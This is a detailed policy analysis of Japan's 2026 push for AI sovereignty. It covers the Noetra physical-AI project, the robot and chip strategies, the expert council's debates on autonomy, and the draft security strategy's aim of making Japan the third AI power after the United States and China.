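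Noetra began full-scale development in July. The day after it began, its partners met the teams behind state-funded industrial data projects to look for ways to work together, according to GENIAC (2026), the economy ministry's programme for AI developers. The model due by March 2027 will be the first real evidence of how well the company can do.

### Ten million robots and the data to train them

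The economy ministry (METI) revised its AI robotics strategy on 30 June. It kept the aim of introducing about 10 million robots by 2040 and extended it to 18 areas, adding restaurants, food and drink manufacturing, and health care, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). The other areas include shipbuilding, construction, farming, policing and defence. The target equals about one robot for every 12 people now living in Japan, and meeting it would require adding an average of roughly 700,000 a year.

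Japan's shortage of workers is the main reason for the target. A care home that cannot hire enough night staff might buy a robot to carry laundry and meals, even if a person would do the job better. The ministry plans to help companies introduce robots and to create a centre for testing them, collecting data and training staff. This could also help robot makers, because each robot in use would produce data they could use to train the next model.

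Such records are much scarcer than text, and ordinary video cannot replace them. Suppose a robot has to push a rubber seal into a car door. A video shows where the seal goes, but not how hard an experienced worker presses or how the worker can tell by touch that it has slipped. A model can learn from a factory's records of camera images, force, movement and results over thousands of attempts. The government is counting on this kind of industrial data as Japan's advantage.

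Economy Minister Akazawa applied the same argument to Japan's problems. An ageing population produces data on care, frequent disasters produce data on rescue and repair, and dismantling the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how sensors and cameras perform under high radiation. Akazawa said these apparent disadvantages could become Japan's path to success, according to GENIAC's report on the project launch.

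At the same event, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Japan's industrial expertise a national asset and urged the country to build its own AI. Nvidia has an interest in that advice because it will supply the chips. But the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio also thought Japan's strengths in robotics and manufacturing put it in a good position.

A country with many factories may still lack data that is ready for training. Companies store records in different formats, often without noting what a worker was trying to do, and may regard them as trade secrets. Data from a robot arm that repeats one movement all day could also be of little use to a robot that must handle unfamiliar objects. The economy ministry has recognised part of this problem. In May it selected nine projects to make manufacturing and other data usable for AI, and two to develop foundation models for robots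 (METI, *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data*, 2026).

The investors' private interests may also conflict. FANUC said its investment in Noetra would help it understand physical AI, and that it would continue its own research. If each robot maker keeps its best data for its own products, Noetra could be left with only ordinary data despite having many investors.

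### Chips and Rapidus

The government's chip policy has two parts. The first is to strengthen production of sensors, microcontrollers and other chips that use older manufacturing processes, in which Japan has experience. A robot needs many of these chips to measure its surroundings and control its motors. The second is to make the most advanced chips domestically, an effort centred on the company Rapidus.

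Rapidus started in 2022 with backing from Toyota, Sony, NTT and five other large Japanese companies. It is building a factory in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, to make chips with a 2-nanometre process based on technology from IBM. The number names a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part of the chip. Chips from generations with smaller numbers generally do more calculations with the same electricity.

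The company produced its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aimed to begin mass production in 2027. The state was taking nearly all the early financial risk. By spring 2025 it had promised the company about 1.7 trillion yen, while the eight founding investors had put in only 7.3 billion yen.

Rapidus has made a working transistor but is still far from running a profitable factory. It has to make complete chips with few defects and find customers who will order enough of them. Tenstorrent, a North American designer of AI chips, was an early partner, but large buyers could already buy from TSMC in Taiwan, which had far more experience. Customers also have to adapt their designs to each factory's process, so choosing a newcomer can be expensive if production runs late.

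In the growth strategy, the government promises to keep supporting advanced chips and to create domestic demand for them through physical AI. If Japanese robot makers eventually design their own processors, Rapidus could become their supplier. But Noetra's first large computing site will use Nvidia's chips, so Rapidus will not reduce the project's dependence on American technology in its early years.

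### The Fugaku successor, data centres and the power grid

Japan is also replacing Fugaku, its flagship supercomputer. In August 2025 RIKEN announced that it would develop the successor with Fujitsu and Nvidia and start using it around 2030. Fujitsu is designing the CPUs and Nvidia is contributing the AI chips. RIKEN hopes some programs will run up to 100 times faster than on Fugaku while using a similar amount of electricity.

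The machine, FugakuNEXT, will mainly serve researchers. They could, for example, use an AI model to pick promising materials and then test them in a detailed physical simulation on the same computer. That would help Japan's work on AI for science, but it would not provide the everyday computing that companies and hospitals need.

Japan needs more data centres for that, and connecting them to the grid may be harder than paying for them. In a paper for the expert council's August meeting, Noriko Endo of Waseda University argued that the main obstacle was that transmission equipment was being built too slowly, rather than a shortage of power stations. Endo cited a report that a new site in Inzai, a data centre hub east of Tokyo, faced a wait of up to ten years for electricity. That is the maximum for one area, not an average. A company that began a ten-year wait in 2026 would get its power in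 2036, after the target date for the 30-trillion-yen cloud market.

Building data centres next to a nuclear plant is difficult because the plant's equipment raises the voltage to send electricity to distant cities, and cannot simply lower it again for a neighbour. The transformers needed to lower it are also in short supply. Endo wanted the government to reconsider its rules on grid connections and on data centres that generate their own power.

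The government's strategy includes new power and communications links for data centres. It also supports all-optical networks, which carry data as light from end to end and can connect several smaller sites. Using smaller sites could let companies build where the grid has spare capacity. Endo also saw a security advantage, because a single giant site would be an attractive target in a war.

Endo disagreed with the usual way of measuring autonomy, by the share of Japanese suppliers, because if there is only one such supplier, Japan has merely replaced one dependence with another. Endo would instead ask whether a substitute exists and how long it takes to switch, and would apply the same test to AI, cloud services, electricity and fuel. By that standard, a Japanese data centre that runs on gas from the Middle East is still exposed to a foreign cutoff.

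### Noetra's budget compared with Alphabet's spending

If Noetra's project receives the full 1 trillion yen over five years, it will average 200 billion yen a year, or about $1.24 billion at the June 2026 exchange rate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, more than 70 times as much.

Noetra's first-year budget looks somewhat better, at 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion). But if the total remains 1 trillion yen, that leaves less than $1 billion a year for the other four years. Noetra must also buy chips from an American company, so the same budget would buy fewer chips if the yen weakened.

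The two amounts cover different things. Alphabet's figure is for buildings and equipment that also support search, YouTube and cloud customers, and it excludes most salaries. Noetra's figure covers research as well as computing but excludes the money from its 44 investors. These differences could change the ratio a lot but are unlikely to close the gap. Even the 101.6 trillion yen that the government hopes the whole country will invest in AI and chips comes to about $42 billion a year, less than half of what Alphabet spent in 2025.

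Japanese officials and companies want to avoid competing in general-purpose models. Noetra will concentrate on manufacturing because American and Chinese companies are becoming harder to catch in fields such as cyberdefence, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), which relayed a Nikkei report.

The best argument for this choice is that a factory needs a model that can fit the same rubber seal thousands of times without damaging a door, not the most capable model in the world. If Japanese companies own the records of that work, a richer competitor cannot simply download them. Noetra can also learn from published research and open-weight models, so it doesn't have to pay for every general advance itself. A few billion dollars might then be enough to build a better product for a limited set of tasks.

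But a robot also needs general abilities, such as understanding instructions, recognising unfamiliar objects and working out what to do when something goes wrong. Developers have improved these abilities largely by using more computing power, which favours the companies with the most money. Noetra's schedule starts with language and reasoning and ends with the physical world. By 2031 a foreign competitor might have a general model that can learn to fit the seal from a few hundred examples, which would make Japan's large collection of factory data much less valuable.

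Foreign companies could also obtain the data by offering Japanese manufacturers a better model in return for access to their factories. A carmaker under pressure from foreign rivals might find that offer hard to refuse. Specialising can probably make up for some of the spending gap, but only if Japanese companies share useful data with Noetra before they share it with someone else.

The project could still be worthwhile as insurance against a cutoff of foreign AI. At the August meeting, a member of the expert council wanted Japan to keep the ability to develop AI even where it was not competitive. A second-rate model could provide that insurance if it kept factories running. But it would be unlikely to win Japan 30% of the world market for AI robots, because foreign buyers could choose a better model.

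## August 2026: the third-place aim first appears in a government paper

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after the investment plans came out, the National Security Secretariat proposed a rank for Japan in AI, writing that the country should "establish a position next to the United States and China". The line is on the second-to-last of 21 numbered slides about economic security, which the Secretariat's head presented that day to the expert council on the three security documents.

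### Who sits on the expert council

The government set up the council in April 2026 by formally amending a decision of September 2022, when an earlier panel advised on the previous revision. Minutes from November 2022 show that Kenichiro Sasae, once the Foreign Ministry's top official, chaired the earlier panel. The new council also elected him chair, and three other members served on both bodies.

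The council's charter lists 15 members:

| Background | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Former senior officials and officers | Kenichiro Sasae (Foreign Ministry), Tetsuro Kuroe (Defense Ministry), Koji Yamazaki (Self-Defense Forces) |
| Universities | Noriko Endo, Atsuko Higashino, Yuichi Hosoya, Yutaka Matsuo, Kazuto Suzuki |
| Research funding | Kazuhito Hashimoto, president of the Japan Science and Technology Agency |
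| Companies | Reiko Akiike (Boston Consulting Group), Kanetsugu Mike (MUFG Bank), Takayuki Morita (NEC), Mitsuo Ohya (the materials maker Toray) |
| Media | Kenji Shimizu (Fuji Television), Toshikazu Yamaguchi (the newspaper group Yomiuri) |

Their task is to advise on security in light of six national capabilities. Five come from the 2022 strategy, and the sixth is human resources. The charter also covers research, infrastructure, cybersecurity and funding, but it doesn't mention AI.

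At the first meeting, on 27 April, Takaichi told the members that advances in technologies such as AI and quantum computing had become decisive for security, according to the minutes. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi passed on an estimate from the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command that the American lead over China in AI was only about six months. Koizumi wondered how far behind Japan must be, and said the thought had renewed his sense of crisis.

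One member was more hopeful, saying that other countries saw Japan as technologically advanced even compared with the United States and China, and that Japan should offer the world a third option. The same member admitted that Japan had not agreed on how to make its digital infrastructure autonomous or how far to depend on its ally.

The government publishes the minutes as summaries that do not name the speakers. The investigative news organisation Tansa (2026) objected to this in *「自衛隊と民間の一体化が必要」*, an article on the council, because the public cannot tell who said what and the government could leave out awkward remarks. Tansa gave no example of an omitted remark, but anonymity does make the advice harder to judge. For instance, Morita's company, NEC, is a core member of Noetra and could benefit from a policy of preferring domestic models, but readers of the minutes cannot tell whether he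 argued for one.

Three members, Endo, Suzuki and Hashimoto, handed in signed notes in August, so their views are easier to trace. Matsuo, who chaired the expert panel on the government's AI plan, was not among the 12 members present. The meeting lasted 87 minutes and covered all of economic security.

### What the Secretariat proposed

The National Security Secretariat set out five directions for economic security: a fairer international economic order, a society that can keep working through a long crisis, stronger production, closer links between science and security, and economic security "in the age of AI and data". One goal under the last direction is for Japan to play a major role in creating a trustworthy AI ecosystem centred on the Indo-Pacific and to become the third AI power after the United States and China. A second goal is to reduce supply-chain risks and protect sensitive data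 as the use of AI spreads.

The Secretariat gave three lines of action:

- invest heavily where Japan has a path to winning, including a foundation model for physical AI, and secure autonomy and indispensability in the AI stack
- work more closely with like-minded countries, including developing ones, on applications, models and data infrastructure
- write rules to protect sensitive personal data, guard against risks in connected devices, and make AI safe to use from a security point of view

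The Japanese verb form that joins the regional role and the rank can mean "and" or "and thereby", so it is unclear how the two are related. If the Secretariat meant "thereby", it probably thought partners could bring Japan users, data and influence over standards that Japan could not win with its own models alone. If it meant only "and", building the ecosystem and reaching the rank are separate tasks.

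The word for "position" is also loose. It means roughly "where one stands", and Japanese has a more exact word for a place in a ranking. A position next after two countries ordinarily means third place, but the Secretariat did not give a date, a measure or a list of the countries Japan would have to beat.

Neither of the government's two AI plans had set a target rank for Japan. The closest earlier wording is "third pole" in a draft roadmap for AI robots, but the phrase applied only to robots and does not appear in the final strategy. The August slides appear to be the first official text to set a target rank for Japan in AI as a whole, although a ministry could have used similar words in a less prominent document.

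A council member had also called for a "third pole" in June, but that was a different idea. A third pole is a separate centre that other countries can choose instead of Washington or Beijing, whereas a country can rank third while relying on the United States or China for its chips and best models.

### Why the Secretariat chose some layers over others

The Secretariat arrived at the aim by reviewing what had changed since 2022. Governments were using trade more often to put pressure on other countries, the large economies were rebuilding their factories, and science had become part of national security. The Secretariat treated AI as another change of comparable scale and gave it a separate slide.

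That slide starts from the dominance of American and Chinese models. The Secretariat took its figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that studied AI use in companies, and from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. These figures measure which models people use, but are little help in judging which model would work best in a Japanese factory, where the government hopes to compete.

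The Secretariat concluded that Japan should choose which layers to focus on, since the United States and China want to be strong in every layer and have the resources to try. All the support it listed is for layers near the top of the stack. For physical AI, the state pays for a multimodal model, data collection from robots at work and computing power. Developers of vertical AI get help with computing power, and those who build applications for social problems can win prize money.

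This fits the aim of indispensability quite well, but strength in a few layers does not guarantee a high rank. On that slide, the Secretariat listed no support for data centres or electricity, although it worried about shortages of both. It may have assumed that every other country below the top two would also be strong in only a few layers, in which case a selective strategy could be enough for third place.

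Other parts of the paper contain some of the plan for robots. Under production, the Secretariat wanted to strengthen supplies of parts and materials for technologies that will matter more, and gave humanoid robots as its example. Under science, it wanted Japan to compare its dependence on particular countries with other countries' dependence, and then build technology stacks with friendly countries.

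### The case for Japanese control

According to the minutes of the August meeting, the council's discussion of AI was mostly about how much Japan itself should control. One member called digital sovereignty the foundation of national security and thought that depending too heavily on the United States damaged Japan's autonomy, just as a Chinese chokepoint would.

This member worried about foreign models becoming part of security systems. Users cannot see how such a model reaches its answers, its developer might deliberately change its behaviour, and it may carry the biases of the country that made it. Removing a model from the software that runs a power grid would also take far longer than replacing a chatbot. The member therefore wanted the government to decide in advance which fields should prefer domestic models, and named defence and critical infrastructure.

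The state would support those models by promising to be their first large customer, so that developers had some assured income. Sensitive data would have to be stored in Japan, governed by Japanese law, and held by an operator subject to Japanese law. The member also wanted a national project to organise expert knowledge for use by AI systems, for example by recording how the parts of a system relate to each other. A model trained on general text would lack details such as which valve in a particular waterworks shuts off which district.

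The same member accepted the use of allies' models for frontier science, provided Japan was promised continued supply. This makes the position less strict than the "domestic sovereign cloud" that Ishin proposed in June.

The member who thought Japan could achieve sovereignty across the whole stack also told the council that Japan can't get autonomy in this field by working with allies, because they might stop supply too. The Secretariat's second line of action relies on such cooperation. The June suspension of Anthropic's models supports this member's warning about allies, but it doesn't show that Japan could build every layer, and the minutes give no cost or timetable for doing so.

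### Autonomy with partners

Other members thought the usual idea of strategic autonomy already leaned too far towards a country doing everything itself. One proposed redefining it as a country's ability to choose for itself which capabilities to secure through mutual support with like-minded countries. Another said autonomy includes the supply capacity of allies. Both were talking about supply chains in general, not AI.

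Suzuki had made a similar point in his signed note for the April meeting. He wrote that Japan might be unable to keep up production at home during a war, so autonomy includes supplies from trusted partners and from friendly countries far from the fighting. This argument applies to AI in one respect. If missiles hit data centres near Tokyo, a purely domestic system might stop working, but a copy of the government's systems in Australia could keep running.

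Governments usually divide products into those to make and those to buy. A business-minded member wanted a third group for products that Japan has to buy now but should learn to make later. General-purpose AI models could belong in this group, since Japanese companies need AI today and Noetra will not finish its main model before 2029.

The members also disagreed about how Japan should use its indispensability. Suzuki thought Japan should never use it to coerce others first, but should be able to retaliate. He wanted a legal instrument like the European Union's, which allows the EU to restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on a member state. Another member doubted that Japan could copy it, because the EU has many members and can limit access to its banks and financial markets, and even the EU had never used the instrument. A third member would use such measures only as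 a last resort and together with partners. If Japan came to dominate robot models, it would face this question, and foreign customers might hesitate to depend on a supplier that had prepared to cut them off.

### Endo's test

Endo agreed that Japan was exposed but wanted a different target. She began with the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. The US government may therefore be able to demand data stored on a server in Japan if an American company runs the server.

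In her view, location matters less than who operates the system. She would ask who has the highest level of access, which country's staff handle the machines, including at night, and who keeps the encryption keys. She also thought the debate had focused too much on leaks, when the greater danger in a crisis is that a supplier stops the service or declines to renew the contract.

Endo thought complete self-sufficiency was impossible, so she did not conclude that Japan should own everything. As with data centres, she wanted policy to focus on how replaceable a supplier is and how long switching takes.

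Suppose two ministries use AI to sort benefit claims. The first buys from the only Japanese supplier. The second has contracts with two foreign suppliers, uses one every day and has already tested the other on real claims. On a target for domestic suppliers, the first ministry scores 100% and the second zero.

Now assume that moving to a tested supplier takes two days, and that finding, testing and installing a new one takes six months. The result depends on what goes wrong and on where the foreign suppliers come from:

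| Event | One Japanese supplier | Two American suppliers | One American and one French supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main supplier goes bankrupt or suffers a serious cyberattack | Six months without the service | Two days | Two days |
| The US government stops all American AI services | No interruption, if the supplier uses no American model or cloud | Six months | Two days at most |

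With two American suppliers, the second ministry does much better in an ordinary business failure and much worse in a political cutoff. With suppliers under different governments, it loses at most two days in either event. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure unless one also considers whether the same event could stop them all. In June, Japan's three largest banks were in the position shown in the middle column, with three American suppliers to choose from.

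The test is practical because a ministry can stop using its main supplier for a day and measure how long it takes to switch to another. The Secretariat wanted government and companies to hold joint exercises to find weaknesses, and these could include the test.

The second ministry has to pay for a supplier it hardly uses, keep its data in a form that both systems can read, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. A standby model that nobody has tried for a year may take much longer than two days to start.

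Endo's two quantities also leave out some of the other members' concerns. A ministry that can switch in two days may still have exposed its citizens' data to a foreign government for years, or used a biased model without noticing. She addressed part of this in a separate proposal that the government sort its information by importance and set, for each level, how isolated the system must be, who may access it, who holds the keys and who may work on it. The US Defense Department has such levels, but Japan has no system that links the secrecy of information to the kind of cloud that may hold it.

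The first ministry could cheaply improve its position by keeping a tested open-weight model on its own server. It would then have a Japanese supplier for daily use and a backup that no foreign government could switch off. This arrangement would score better on Endo's test, but a strict preference for domestic models might rule it out.

### Hashimoto's four types of technology policy

Kazuhito Hashimoto's note dealt with research funding, specifically the K Program, the state's programme for developing technologies critical to economic security. He complained that such programmes tend to mix up autonomy and indispensability, and proposed sorting each technology into one of four types. He thought this method would also suit defence research and other security technology.

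Hashimoto did not sort AI himself. The last column suggests where parts of it might go.

| Type | What Japan does | When it fits | A possible AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent autonomy | Develops and keeps the technology alone | Few other sources exist, and a cutoff would be devastating | Software at the core of secret defence systems |
| Joint development | Develops it with friendly countries | Working alone is inefficient, but full dependence is risky | AI for science, as in the Genesis Mission |
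| Reliance on friends | Uses what friendly countries have developed | Japan has confirmed that supply will continue or that substitutes exist | General-purpose models for office work |
| Supply and leverage | Develops it alone, then supplies it to friends to gain influence | Japan leads in something others need | A robot model trained on Japanese factory data |

He would choose a type by asking five questions. Could Japan find a substitute in time if a friendly country stopped supply? How reliable is that country in this technology? Could Japan compete on cost and speed with the people and money it has? Which step in production is the real chokepoint? Could Japan share the technology without losing control of it?

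The first question is close to Endo's test. On the second, Hashimoto warned against simply dividing countries into friends and others. He wanted officials to look at each country's record of export controls in the relevant field. By that standard, the United States became a less reliable supplier of frontier models in June 2026, though it remained Japan's ally.

His method produces an awkward result for the frontier models that Japan wants for cyberdefence. A cutoff could do serious harm and substitutes are weaker, which points to independent autonomy. But Japan probably could not build an equal model in time, so that option fails on cost and speed. Reliance on friends fails on continuity. That leaves joint development, which would need a partner willing to share its best model.

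Hashimoto saw a risk in how governments usually choose what to fund. If they begin with threats, they find weaknesses to repair but overlook strengths they could use, while relying first on researchers' proposals may miss something vital because nobody in Japan is working on it. He would run both searches, compare the results and review the sorting regularly, for example every year. He also warned against funding too much of any one type, since doing everything alone wastes money and depending on friendly countries for everything leaves Japan with nothing they need.

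### Defence orders as a market for Japanese AI

Members returned several times to the lack of customers. According to the minutes of the June meeting, one member had argued that Anthropic grew by finding a large demand for AI that writes computer programs, and that defence could be Japan's equivalent. Under this proposal, the armed forces would order AI applications, which would need a defence foundation model and computing power for it. Military equipment would also need chips that can run AI locally, which Rapidus could make. Civilian companies could later use the same supply chain.

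A member argued similarly in August that foreign investors are building AI capacity for demand they expect years from now, while Japanese investors are too cautious to do the same. Military procurement is easier to predict, the member said, so the government could work backwards from its purchasing plans to create steady orders for each layer.

Japan's defence market may be too small to support this plan. According to another member in June, spending on defence equipment was 0.9% of GDP in 2024, compared with 2.3% in the United States and 1.4% in Britain, and AI would get only part of it. Planned increases in defence spending would help, but selling to the military could also draw developers away from making products for factories and care homes, where the government expects most of the demand for robots.

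In August a member pointed out that the Defense Ministry and the Self-Defense Forces were not used to handling data for AI, which makes them a poor first customer. A recent law allows the government to share sensitive economic security information with approved companies, but the member said that nobody had used it yet. In June a member had proposed following the example of medicine, where a law lets outside companies work with patient records once identifying details are removed. Military data would need similar treatment before a start-up could train a model on it.

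### The council's autumn meetings

The council moved on to defence production and money in the autumn. At its fifth meeting, on 27 October, the defence and economy ministries said they were considering a new public corporation to invest in defence companies, own factories and handle equipment exports, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *防衛産業を支える新法人の設立を検討 政府の有識者会議に資料 財務省は利払費16.6兆円を示す*. Its factories could make drones or other equipment that uses AI, but the ministries proposed the corporation for the defence industry as a whole.

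The finance ministry told the same meeting that interest payments on the public debt came to 16.6 trillion yen (about $103 billion at the June exchange rate). Every large commitment to Japanese AI developers, including a promise to be their first customer, has to compete with those payments for budget money. Tansa still listed AI among the council's topics on 20 November, when its members were preparing their report for early December.

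## November to early December 2026: what the draft declares

While the expert council was preparing its report, officials began showing the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) what they planned to write in the three security documents. The public learned of the AI goal from news agencies and newspapers, which each described a different part of the draft. Foreign outlets then translated and shortened some of these reports.

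### Who reported what

The general outline of the planned National Security Strategy came first. Several people involved described it on 10 November, according to Phoenix TV's *日本拟修订《国家安全保障战略》，框架方案曝光* (2026). The next day, officials from the National Security Secretariat, the Foreign Ministry and the Defense Ministry briefed the LDP's defence and security committees, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自民、安保三文書の改定へ党内議論を開始 防衛省は無人機や太平洋側の守りなど5事項を検討* (2026).

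The AI passages followed about two weeks later. By 24 November the newspaper Sankei had described the draft measures on economic security, including the idea of AI sovereignty. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk summarised Sankei's report in *借鑒烏克蘭 日本安保三文書修訂將強調基礎建設「韌性」* (2026). On 25 November Jiji Press reported that Japan aimed to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China, and that the LDP had broadly approved the outline. Kyodo News, citing a source familiar with the draft, reported the aim of becoming the third AI power, the pursuit of autonomy in AI and a role for Japan in the Indo-Pacific.

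Foreign newspapers reported the story on 26 November. The Chinese newspaper Global Times covered it in one sentence, quoting the aim as a position "second only to the United States and China" and adding that Japan will seek a leading role in the Indo-Pacific. Utusan Malaysia's *Jepun sasar muncul kuasa besar AI global selepas AS dan China* (2026) stated the rank most explicitly, putting Japan's target at third place.

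Jiji's report is the best sourced because it describes an outline that the government formally presented to the ruling party. Kyodo relied on an unnamed person, and Sankei's details come through a Chinese translation. The reports agree on the main points, but they probably all draw on the same text. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what the draft contained in late November, but much weaker evidence of what the Cabinet will adopt.

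### Less reliance, or no excessive reliance

Jiji reported that the government will call for reducing Japan's reliance on other countries for AI. The Sankei report, as summarized by Newtalk, differs slightly, describing AI sovereignty as using AI while avoiding excessive dependence on other countries.

The choice of words could matter to a ministry that has tested two models from different countries and keeps a foreign open-weight model on its own server as a backup. The ministry might already satisfy the second wording, but under the first it would still be under pressure to replace a foreign model with a Japanese one. The second wording is closer to the LDP's 2020 definition of strategic autonomy and to the July AI plan, so it is probably closer to the Japanese text too.

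Both versions start from the premise that economic and technological strength determines what a country can do in diplomacy and defence. The government also wants a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries. To get one, it plans to invest intensively in automated driving and physical AI, Jiji reported. Self-driving cars are a form of physical AI, so naming automated driving separately suggests that the government gives it priority.

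Jiji did not report who would receive the money. A subsidy that helped Japanese carmakers install the British company Wayve's system would put more self-driving cars on Japanese roads but increase their reliance on a foreign model. A subsidy for a Japanese developer would reduce that reliance, though the cars might arrive later. Newtalk, citing Sankei, reports that the government stresses developing domestic industry.

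### The Secretariat as command post

Sankei also reported that the National Security Secretariat is to take on a new role as the command post for AI in the government's security ministries and agencies. The aim is for all of them to make full use of the technology.

A central office would be useful if, for example, the Defense Ministry, the Foreign Ministry and the coast guard all wanted AI to help track suspicious ships. If each bought its own system, the three might store their data in different formats and be unable to combine their findings. The Secretariat could set a common format and decide which information each model may handle.

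A central choice could also create a new weak point. If all three used the same American model, an order like the one of 12 June would stop them all at once. Newtalk's summary mentions neither a requirement for a second supplier nor any power over the ministries' budgets or purchases. Without that power, a command post may do little more than issue guidance.

This task concerns how the state uses AI. It would do little by itself to move Japan up a ranking of AI powers, since ministries could learn to use foreign models very well.

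### Resilience on the Ukrainian model

Sankei devoted much of its coverage to resilience, an idea the government bases on Ukraine's experience of a long war. Ukrainians have repaired damaged roads and power stations quickly, and keeping daily life going has sustained morale. The Japanese government concludes that the Self-Defense Forces can fight for a long time only if the public understands the need and daily life and industry continue.

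Under the draft measures, the government wants an industrial base that can recover quickly from physical damage after an attack, and alternative suppliers in case another country bans exports. It would also strengthen shipping capacity, make data centres more secure and protect data that matters for national security. Newtalk reported that officials and companies would work together on continuous "comprehensive risk assessments" to prepare for cyberattacks and other threats.

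AI is vulnerable to both kinds of disruption, but Ukraine's example helps mainly with the first. A crew can repair a data centre's power line while engineers move the work to another site, but repairs can't restore a foreign model that its developer has switched off on government orders.

The government has adopted the term "collective resilience" for diversifying suppliers of goods together with like-minded countries. Newtalk links the term to China's restrictions on rare earths. According to CCTV News' *日本政府计划将“集体韧性”写入安保战略* (2026), officials presented the idea to the LDP on 11 November. They want to include allies and emerging and developing countries, and to cooperate on energy and food supplies.

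This resembles the August argument of several expert council members that autonomy should include partners' supply capacity. It is further from the view of the member who thought allies might also cut Japan off. But the reports apply collective resilience to materials, energy and food, not to AI models, so the government would still have to decide how far an ally counts as a safe supplier of models.

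### The goal's place in the new strategy

Since only the National Security Strategy dealt with economic security in 2022, the AI goal will almost certainly go into that document.

The new strategy is to have a chapter on fundamental changes in Japan's security environment. Phoenix TV listed six of them:

- the free and open international order based on the rule of law
- AI and other technologies
- new ways of fighting
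- the use of the economy as a weapon
- the balance of power in the Indo-Pacific
- the form that states and societies should take

AI has its own entry and is also relevant to most of the others. An army can use it to find targets, and a government can withhold it to put pressure on another country. The 2022 strategy mentioned AI as an aid to intelligence analysts, so it has become considerably more prominent in four years.

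Phoenix TV said the entry on the economy as a weapon reflects China's tighter controls on critical minerals. It did not mention the American suspension of Anthropic's models, which would also fit that entry.

In response to the six changes, the government plans to strengthen the six elements of national power that it listed in the expert council's charter in April. The 2022 strategy included all of them except human resources.

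The shortage of people is severe enough to explain the addition. Extrapolating from fiscal 2024 figures, the Defense Ministry found that the Self-Defense Forces could shrink from about 220,000 members to about 130,000 by 2045, 日本時事新聞 reported. The projection does not account for better pay and conditions, so the real fall could be smaller. Human resources are also supposed to include AI specialists, according to Newtalk. The armed forces, ministries and Japanese developers would then compete for many of the same people.

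Another planned chapter covers the economic and fiscal measures needed to increase national power. The government hopes for a "virtuous circle" in which defence and the economy strengthen each other. In AI, this could work if the armed forces bought Japanese systems and the developers then sold versions of them to factories. The council's doubts about the size of Japan's defence market apply here too.

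#### A broader definition of economic security

The government also plans to redefine economic security. The 2022 strategy defined it as protecting national interests through economic measures. The draft that Sankei described defines it as the "fundamental foundation" of national security, consisting of efforts that support the deterrence, response and resilience of society as a whole.

The definition used to be based on a policy's means and is now based on its purpose, which makes it easier to justify an AI policy as economic security. For example, a rule on who may hold the encryption keys for a government cloud supports resilience, though it is not obviously an economic measure. The new definition is no more useful than the old one for identifying which industries matter.

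The draft also gives economic security a higher status by treating it as a foundation for other policies. In August, the Secretariat described it as one way of turning national power into security. The new status could make economic security less likely to lose out to other policies in a dispute over money, but whether it has any effect will depend on budgets.

#### Economic security in foreign policy

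Economic security will also be a priority in diplomacy. The government plans to develop AI and quantum technology with other countries, and to use existing trade rules and reform of the World Trade Organization to shape an international order that suits Japan, according to CCTV News. It also intends to use AI to collect, analyse and send out information.

The outline described by Phoenix TV includes the strategic use of development aid for economic security, and guidelines for international cooperation that cover Official Security Assistance. Japan already uses both kinds of assistance in the Indo-Pacific, mainly for cables, boats and radar. New guidelines could allow more spending on AI, but the published details include no such plan.

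### The wording of August and November compared

The government kept most of the August proposal. The table sets the Secretariat's slides of 4 August against what the outlets reported in November.

| Subject | August slides | November reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | "Establish a position next to the United States and China" | A position "second only to the United States and China" (Global Times); a leading AI nation after the two (Jiji) |
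| Indo-Pacific | A major role in creating a trustworthy AI ecosystem centred on the region | A leading role in the region (Global Times) |
| Dependence | Autonomy and indispensability in the AI stack | Less reliance on other countries (Jiji); AI sovereignty, autonomy and indispensability (Newtalk, from Sankei) |
| Investment | Heavy investment where Japan has a path to winning, including a foundation model for physical AI | Intensive investment in automated driving and physical AI (Jiji) |
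| Partners | Work with like-minded countries on applications, models and data infrastructure | Joint development of AI and quantum technology (CCTV News) |
| Data and safety | Rules on sensitive personal data, connected devices and the safe use of AI | Better protection of security-related data and of data centres (Newtalk, from Sankei) |
| Use by the state | Not among the three lines of action | The Secretariat as command post for AI in security ministries (Newtalk, from Sankei) |

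The phrase about rank has hardly changed. Jiji's version, "a leading AI nation after the United States and China", is a little looser because it could describe one of several countries in a second group. Global Times put the phrase in quotation marks, and its Chinese wording closely matches the August slide, so the looseness probably comes from Jiji's English rather than from the Japanese text.

The regional aim may have become more ambitious. A major role in building an AI ecosystem leaves room for other major participants, such as India or Australia, while a leading role means they would follow Japan at least some of the time. But Global Times had only one sentence, and its editors could have changed "major" to "leading" while cutting the rest. The words "trustworthy" and "ecosystem" are also missing from its version, perhaps for the same reason.

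The order of the two aims also differs. The August slide puts the regional role first and leaves its connection to the rank unclear, while Global Times puts the rank first and joins the two with "and". If the draft follows the Global Times order, the government is less likely to mean that regional leadership is the way to reach third place. It could be treating them as separate aims, or even hoping that a high rank will attract partners.

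The new investment area is automated driving. Jiji does not mention the foundation model, but this does not suggest that the government has dropped it, since Noetra, the company building the model, already has a contract until March 2028. An outline for a ten-year strategy could reasonably name a field without listing a particular project.

The main addition is the Secretariat's role in the state's own use of AI. Its August slides on economic security were largely about what Japan should make and with whom. By November the government had also set out who would direct the use of AI inside its security ministries.

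### No date, budget, measure or minister

Neither Jiji nor Newtalk's summary of Sankei gives a date for reaching the goal. The 2022 strategy covers roughly ten years, so a new one of the same length would run to about 2036. The government's investment forecasts run to fiscal 2040. Without a date, a minister could answer any disappointing comparison by saying that Japan was still working toward the goal.

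The reports contain no budget for the goal either. The 101.6 trillion yen for AI and chips in the growth strategy is only a forecast. The action plan the government is preparing for the end of the year might show which AI projects get money first. Even then, it would be hard to separate spending on the third-place goal from spending the government had already planned.

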